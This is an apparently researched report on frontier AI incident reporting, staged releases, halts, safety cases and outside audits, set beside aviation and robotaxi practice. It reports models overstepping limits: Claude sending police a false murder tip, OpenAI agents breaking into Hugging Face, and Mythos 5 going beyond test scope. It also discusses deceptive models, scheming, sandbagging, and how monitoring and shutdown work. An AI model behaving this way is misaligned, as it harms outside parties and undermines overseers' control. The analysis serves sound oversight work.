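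| November 2023 | Cruise recalls 950 cars, and its chief executive resigns. |
| June 2024 | The utilities commission approves a penalty of $112,500. |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to file extra reports, including its mileage and software changes. |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits that it filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agrees to a $500,000 fine. |
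| December 2024 | General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business. |

The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. A regulator that can stop a service therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to report honestly than one that can only impose fines.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards government at Cruise, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. If that is right, a company can leave out the most important fact about a crash without anyone deciding to hide it. Deadlines don't solve this problem, because Cruise's first report to NHTSA was on time. Regulators would depend less on a company's candour if they required the full video and the car's logs along with the written account.

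Cruise could not have hidden the crash, because it happened on a public street and firefighters had to free the woman from under the car. But only Cruise had the records that explained why the car had moved again. When an AI model misbehaves during a developer's own tests, the developer may be the only one who knows it happened.

### The rules for AI incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The strictest requirements apply to frontier models, and they differ most in what counts as an incident.

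#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
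- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, adds deadlines. Once signatories learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is solved, and a final report within 60 days of solving it. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, must still report without undue delay but have no fixed deadline.

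The rules do not always make clear which incidents developers must report. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act does not list them among its serious harms, so a developer might decide that a break-in with no lasting damage does not count. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so it is unclear whether it covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test. Herbosch (2026) judges in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

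#### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
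- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Developers lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.

The statute adds a fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

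These thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. State officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), so the state may sue over an incident that falls below SB 53's thresholds.

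California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*). Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts them from the public. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). These summaries could reveal a growing danger before anyone is hurt, but the developer decides what its assessments examine.

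The attorney general enforces the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a serious weakness for reports about internal use, because outsiders see little that could make them suspicious.

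#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Its definition of an incident, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's, so it will have similar gaps. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

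| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California's |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
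| Who receives reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| In force | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |

#### What the public can see

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027. The reporting thresholds are so high that the first summary could be nearly empty and show little about how often models misbehave.

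For now, the public has to rely on what companies disclose and on databases compiled from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one such database. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) counts three organisations affected by break-ins by models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. About a week after the entry's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. Such databases can make incidents easier to find and compare, but they can't include incidents that a company has kept to itself or failed to notice.

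### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

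Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The list of forbidden actions failed because nobody had thought to include form submissions.

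The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it on to investigators (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)). They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and several others. In some, Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on an outside server or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effect and said it had notified each government agency involved. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

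#### Would the rules have caught it?

| Rule | Would Anthropic have had to report the tip? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model did not deceive Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 may also be too small to count as a frontier model. |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons, even if the law had been in force. |
| EU AI Act | Almost certainly not, because the tip caused no serious harm. If it had led European police to arrest an innocent person, the breach of that person's rights might have counted. |

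The outcome depended partly on luck. If the tip had not been marked as spam, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, even though the model's behavior and the gap in Anthropic's instructions would have been the same. The AI rules depend mainly on the resulting harm, so they miss dangerous mistakes that happen to do no damage.

Even a lower threshold would not have guaranteed a prompt report, because SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic could have taken 66 days to discover it and still met the deadline by reporting on day 81. A developer that searches its records carefully may take on more legal duties than one that seldom looks. ASRS avoids this incentive not to look by starting its 10 days when the person should have known. AI laws could do the same, though regulators would first have to decide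 how closely a developer should watch its models.

The Philadelphia case is better suited to a system like ASRS, which accepts reports of harmless events and looks for patterns. If governments required a formal report for every web form a model submitted by mistake, officials would receive far more than they could read, most of them trivial. Other developers did not learn about the case until October. A developer that had heard about it in July could have checked whether its own instructions allowed models to submit forms.

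### What AI lacks beside aviation

#### A place to send near misses

No law requires developers to report harmless failures like the Philadelphia one, and AI has no established equivalent of NASA to collect confidential reports of them from individuals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, predicts that incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. It argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious ones. That would help, but a system limited to serious incidents would still gather evidence only after harm had occurred.

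The anonymity that ASRS offers would be hard to copy in frontier AI. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a report detailed enough to be useful may identify the company, and perhaps the team. The body that receives reports might have to share the details only with other developers and publish a shorter account, as Anthropic did when it left out the names of the organisations affected.

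#### Protection for the people who report

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers, but only if the employees' job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across the Philadelphia tip in a log might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law covers. EU protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act is broader, but a harmless failure may not breach the Act.

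Neither law rewards a company for openness. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish the false tip, and doing so brought unfavourable headlines that a company with the same finding could have avoided by keeping quiet. Limited immunity could reduce this disadvantage, but critics could fairly object that it would shield companies from responsibility for careless testing.

ASRS's conditions for immunity answer part of that objection. Immunity on the same terms might cover a false tip that did no harm, if the developer reported it promptly. It would not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, so it would not have protected Cruise. But ASRS protects individuals from losing their licences, and nobody can be sure that similar immunity would change a large company's behaviour as much. The safest place to start would be protecting employees, including contractors, who report near misses.

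#### Exposure data

Anthropic's searches illustrate why a count of AI incidents needs a denominator, such as the number of records searched. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. It missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other cases as severe.

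| What Anthropic searched | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Records of many kinds | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they describe nearly the same incidents. The first is more useful for judging what a model might do in a cybersecurity test that accidentally has internet access. The second makes the risk look smaller because it includes a huge number of records in which the model probably had no chance to break into anything. A developer that reports incidents should also report how much opportunity its models had to cause them. It might measure this in hours of work with internet access, or in the number of forms a model submitted.

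The fourth case also shows that a developer can miss a substantial share of its incidents. It took about seven months to discover, even though the company had all the records. A developer that searches less thoroughly will report fewer incidents and look safer in a simple count.

#### An investigator

No agency has the NTSB's powers to investigate AI incidents. A developer usually investigates its own model, chooses which records to search and writes the public account. Anthropic is candid about the gap in its instructions in its account of the Philadelphia case, but outsiders can't check how many similar cases it missed.

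*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine developers' safety claims. The auditors would look at internal use as well as released products, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. They would know more about a company's systems than an investigator brought in only after an incident.

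Auditors would still be a weaker check than the NTSB if the developer paid them and could choose not to rehire them. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and call for research into other ways to pay auditors. Some developers have agreed to outside assessments, but these cover only what the developer accepts. An investigator for serious AI incidents would need legal power to obtain logs, model versions and internal messages, and a duty to publish its findings. It would also need to be free to investigate incidents in which nobody was hurt, as the NTSB did in Austin.

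## See how frontier AI developers apply these practices

In 2026 the leading AI developers began to release models in stages, halt work that looked unsafe, write structured safety arguments and let outsiders examine them. OpenAI tightened many of its rules after its models broke into another company's systems in July. The developers designed these measures themselves and mostly decide when to apply them.

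### A break-in before release

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities and relied on other controls to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

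METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents (copies of a model working on their own) had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese. A careful release decision therefore could not have prevented the harm.

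Anthropic's models have also affected outsiders during tests. Anthropic searched its records and found four break-ins. In each case, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic says that a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and that the same outside partner had built all four tests.

The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Claude Mythos 5. In nine of its 43 test runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so the figure is poor evidence about how those models would behave.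 The results do strongly suggest that a test with internet access needs the same precautions as real use.

### Who may use a new model first

#### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic chooses who may use a model's most dangerous abilities, whereas online platforms start with randomly chosen users. It releases the same underlying model under two names. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organisations in fields such as cybersecurity and biomedical research.

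| Date in 2026 | General release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| April | None | Mythos Preview |
| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |

At first, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient and gave only a handful of organisations access to the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later. That version had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

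Such a quick change could be due to better safeguards or a lower standard, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse. It evidently does not think the current filters are good enough for its next models.

This arrangement is a sensible way to limit misuse, because a criminal is less likely to get the unrestricted version. It protects much less against a model that exceeds its instructions. The UK testers were the kind of user Anthropic approves, and Mythos 5 still acted outside the test.

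The restricted release also differs from an A/B test, because the approved organisations are unusual users and have a less restricted model. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what the public will do with Fable.

#### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞 summarises the differences:

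| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff members' daily work, with access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Tasks for individuals and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event |

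Alignment here means training the model to behave as its developer intends. Classifiers are programs that recognise and block dangerous requests or actions.

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model in training has not finished its safety training, and it takes far more actions than people can review one by one. Research can also involve larger groups of agents than ordinary users run, and OpenAI once used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

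Before staff may use a model in their normal work, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves in realistic situations. Before public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and looks again at the alerts from internal use. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

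The internal stage has already revealed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a single task for long periods. When a limited group of staff used it, it failed in ways that no existing test had covered. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

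This resembles a canary release on a social media platform, where a faulty feed annoys the staff who try it. A mistake could do more harm here, because a misbehaving model could change source code or send confidential data outside the company. OpenAI treats the move to internal use as a major increase in risk.

#### Fourteen days before capabilities research

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is an experiment in which Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more powerful.

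How much this wait reveals depends on how often the model misbehaves and whether anyone notices. Suppose staff use the model for other work during the wait, and it does something seriously wrong once every 10 days on average. The chance of at least one such event in 14 days is 1 − e^(−1.4), or 75%. If it happens once every 100 days, the chance falls to 13%. Two weeks is therefore long enough to catch a common fault, but two weeks without an incident is little evidence that the model has no rare ones.

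### Halts

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work for several different reasons in the second half of 2026:

| When | What the company stopped | Why |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Summer, for two weeks | OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen isolation and monitoring |
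| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

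Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

These halts were disruptive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many other jobs paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

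One reason for caution was Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules require safeguards while such a model is being developed, even if the company never releases it.

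#### How fast is a 35-second stop?

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI research environment sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused its most capable models for 11 days, investigated, and blocked the connection in two independent ways.

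OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to stop the activity. Under the rule it had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. If this alert was top-priority, the response took about two hours too long.

OpenAI now has a faster way to stop research jobs that run a model. *Control Room* describes a central system that covers every such job and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if researchers forgot to build a stop function into their programs. If the system fails, the models stop too.

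The design is sound, because stopping a research job seldom hurts anyone. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to act. In an invented example, 10,000 agents each take one action every five seconds:

| Time until the agents stop | Actions they take |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 70,000 |
| 30 minutes | 3.6 million |
| 2.5 hours | 18 million |

Taking too long to decide to stop a model would do far more harm than a slow shutdown mechanism. OpenAI has partly addressed this by making jobs stop automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For less obvious misbehaviour, the company still depends on people to interpret the alert.

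#### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said fell short of the company's alignment standards (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts and then had to withdraw it.

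Independent scientists welcomed the decision. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem without fixing its cause.

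That warning matters for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). To judge whether the delay fixed the problem, outsiders would need results from tests that OpenAI had not used to improve the model.

#### Who can order a halt

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This structure resembles Waymo's tiers of reviewers. But California's DMV can also take Waymo's cars off the freeways, whereas no outside body ordered any of the halts in the table.

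A voluntary halt can still be worthwhile. Anthropic delayed its pretraining even though no incident required it to and competing American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics doubt the delay is long enough to make much difference. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

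The estimate is a good reason not to count the delay as a large gain in time. But the delay is also meant to protect the next model's weights from theft, and the estimate is less useful for judging that. Six weeks may be enough to fix particular security weaknesses, regardless of the overall pace of AI.

### Safety arguments

OpenAI wants to bring written safety arguments into training as well as release. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of ability makes a model more complex in ways hard to predict.

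Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published arguments detailed enough for outsiders to criticise.

#### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

A model schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way. The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of its surroundings.
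2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both steps hold, the developer does not have to prove that the model's goals are good. That would be a great advantage, because nobody can reliably inspect a model's goals.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside. Six reviewers each worked on it for about a day a week over three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield developed with Rushby, and which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. The work went roughly like this:

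1. Each reviewer read the case alone and listed concerns, so that they would not all follow the first opinion.
2. They checked what the case covered and whether each step followed logically.
3. They worked out for themselves how a model inside Google could cause severe harm.
4. They judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
5. They wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case fails.

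The reviewers found some gaps early. The case did not define severe harm, so they had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. It covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the case to make a decision about the model or had written it only as research.

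They also used historical examples to argue against the first step. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 did even more damage. Neither failure required anyone to hide, because in each case one bad change got through ordinary controls.

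Both incidents refute the idea that normal oversight of employees prevents severe harm, an idea Google DeepMind had used to argue that a model would need exceptional stealth. But they were accidents, so they do not show that a scheming model could get the same kind of access.

#### What a failed test proves

The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the particular tests. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. To compare the two, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

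strength of evidence = P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

They did not publish numbers, because any figures would have been too subjective, but invented ones can illustrate the idea. Suppose a model that can reliably do the tested tasks has a 10% chance of failing the tests, and a model that can't has a 95% chance. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks this ability by 9.5. An observer who started at 50% would become about 90% confident that the model lacks it.

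But a model could fail the test and still have the ability in real use, perhaps because it lacked the right tools during the test or deliberately did badly. If such a model would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises the odds that the model lacks the ability by a factor of only 1.6, and the observer ends up 61% confident that it does.

The three counter-cases develop this and two related objections:

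| What the safety case relies on | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Tests of behaviour | The tests are narrow and cannot rule out that the model deliberately underperformed. |
| Human oversight | Models work faster than people and produce more than people can review. Many copies can also make the same mistake at once, and tired staff may trust them too readily. |
| Evidence about the model alone | Other safety-critical industries also check how the company works, for example how it manages risk and changes. |

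Barrett and colleagues also point out that a developer is always trying to make its models better at planning and understanding their situation. The case weakens as the developer succeeds, so the developer should state in the case which new results would invalidate it.

These objections are serious if the case is used to make a decision about a powerful model, but less damaging to it as research. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, which counters the developer's bias but may introduce one of their own. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so some missing documents may exist inside the company. They praised the company for publishing the argument and its tests, which made their review possible.

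#### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models used internally as well as public ones. Its argument about misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) has eight main claims. These include the claims that models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

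Four arguments support the claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", but each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify greater confidence if they could fail independently, but they add much less if they share a weakness, such as models recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low in July 2026, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher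 risk.

A model's risk may be rated low because its safeguards are good or because its abilities are limited, and the reason matters as much as the rating. Good safeguards might also protect people from the next model. A developer that relies on limited ability has to repeat its assessment with every large improvement, and may find that the new model is too capable for the argument to hold.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar mix of agreement and doubt about a different risk, that AI will speed up AI research too much for people to control. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is more important than the shared conclusion suggests, because an early warning is useful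 only if the company acts when there is a reasonable chance that a model has crossed the threshold.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

METR has examined Anthropic's work on very different terms:

| Review in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | It could veto the review or redact any part, but removed nothing |
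| Automated AI research, November | A private version of the risk report and extensive other confidential data | It could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as relatively lightweight. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but says none of its conclusions changed.

The November work went much deeper, but readers can check less of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

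That is a legitimate concern, especially in a study of what speeds up AI research. It also means the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compares METR's arrangement to that of examiners who work inside a bank. The comparison is a little generous because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can end its evaluators' access.

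In November, OpenAI made its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Close access can reveal weaknesses that a written safety argument would not. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) and its October tests at OpenAI both found gaps in how the companies monitored their agents. A developer that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to allow such tests.

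The terms depend on the developer's consent, so they could still get worse at any time. Amodei proposes to legally require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing, audits, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry. The public would most need assessors after an unwelcome report, and a law could give them the right to stay.

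## Check whether the conditions behind each practice hold for frontier AI

Robotaxi companies and online platforms can learn from experience because most of their failures are ones they notice and survive. A frontier AI developer that copies their methods needs the same to be true of its models. Six conditions matter most:

1. Early failures are small, visible and reversible, so engineers find a fault before it does serious damage.
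2. Engineers can count exposure and so turn a number of failures into a rate.
3. The next period resembles the last, in how people use the system and in the system itself.
4. The operator can limit the operating domain and keep the system inside it.
5. There is something to compare the system with, such as human drivers or the previous version.
6. The system behaves the same way in a test as in real use.

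Each practice depends on some of these more than others:

| Practice | Conditions it needs most | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating what testing can show | Countable exposure, a next period like the last, the same behaviour when tested | A clean record is weak evidence about future use |
| Confining the adaptive part | A limited operating domain, visible failures | The monitor has no boundary to enforce |
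| Approving changes in advance | The same behaviour when tested, something to compare with | An unsafe version passes |
| Writing a safety case for a release | The same behaviour when tested, something to compare with | The argument depends on misleading tests or an arbitrary standard |
| Staged rollout and A/B tests | Small, visible and reversible failures, something to compare with | The first stage does serious harm, or nobody notices the harm |
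| Monitoring and rollback | Visible and reversible failures, countable exposure | The operator acts too late or cannot undo the damage |
| Incident reporting | Visible failures, countable exposure, a next period like the last | The lesson comes too late or does not apply to the next system |

Whether the conditions hold depends on the kind of harm:

| Condition | Everyday harm to users | Misuse by skilled attackers | Models acting against their developers' intentions |
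|---|---|---|---|
| Small, visible, reversible failures | Often, except for slow harms | Seldom, and nobody can recall published weights | Often so far, but more capable models may hide their failures |
| Countable exposure | Yes | Poorly, since a few attackers matter more than millions of ordinary users | Partly |
| Next period like the last | Roughly | No, because attackers change their methods | No, because each new model is more capable |
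| Limited operating domain | Weakly | Yes if the developer vets users, no if it publishes the weights | Only while isolation holds |
| Something to compare with | Yes, the previous version | Partly | Very little |
| Same behaviour when tested | Mostly | Doubtful | Nobody can assume it |

### Everyday harm to users

Flattery and bad advice resemble problems that online platforms already manage. A bad answer usually does a little harm to one person. The developer can count conversations, compare a new version with the old one, and withdraw the new one within a day or so.

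A model can make the same mistake with all its users at once, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in April 2025. A thousand human advisers would make different mistakes, and some would notice the mistakes others made.

Some of these harms are also hard to detect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes one that built up slowly. After a 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025, chat records showed that ChatGPT had given harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many chats over several months. A test of single answers could easily miss such a pattern. A developer would have to follow the same users over time to find it, which raises privacy concerns, and rolling back the model could not undo the death.

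Developers can do more to make their tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety tests cover too little, are unrepresentative and can be recognised as tests. Instead, they take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the opening of each and let the new model write the next reply.

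They tested the method on GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A baseline built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

This is good evidence that replaying real conversations can show which common problems will get worse. Replaying is less useful for slow harms, because the new model writes only one reply and nobody sees how the user would have reacted. It may also miss rare harms. If a harm occurs once in a million replies, 100,000 replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of showing it.

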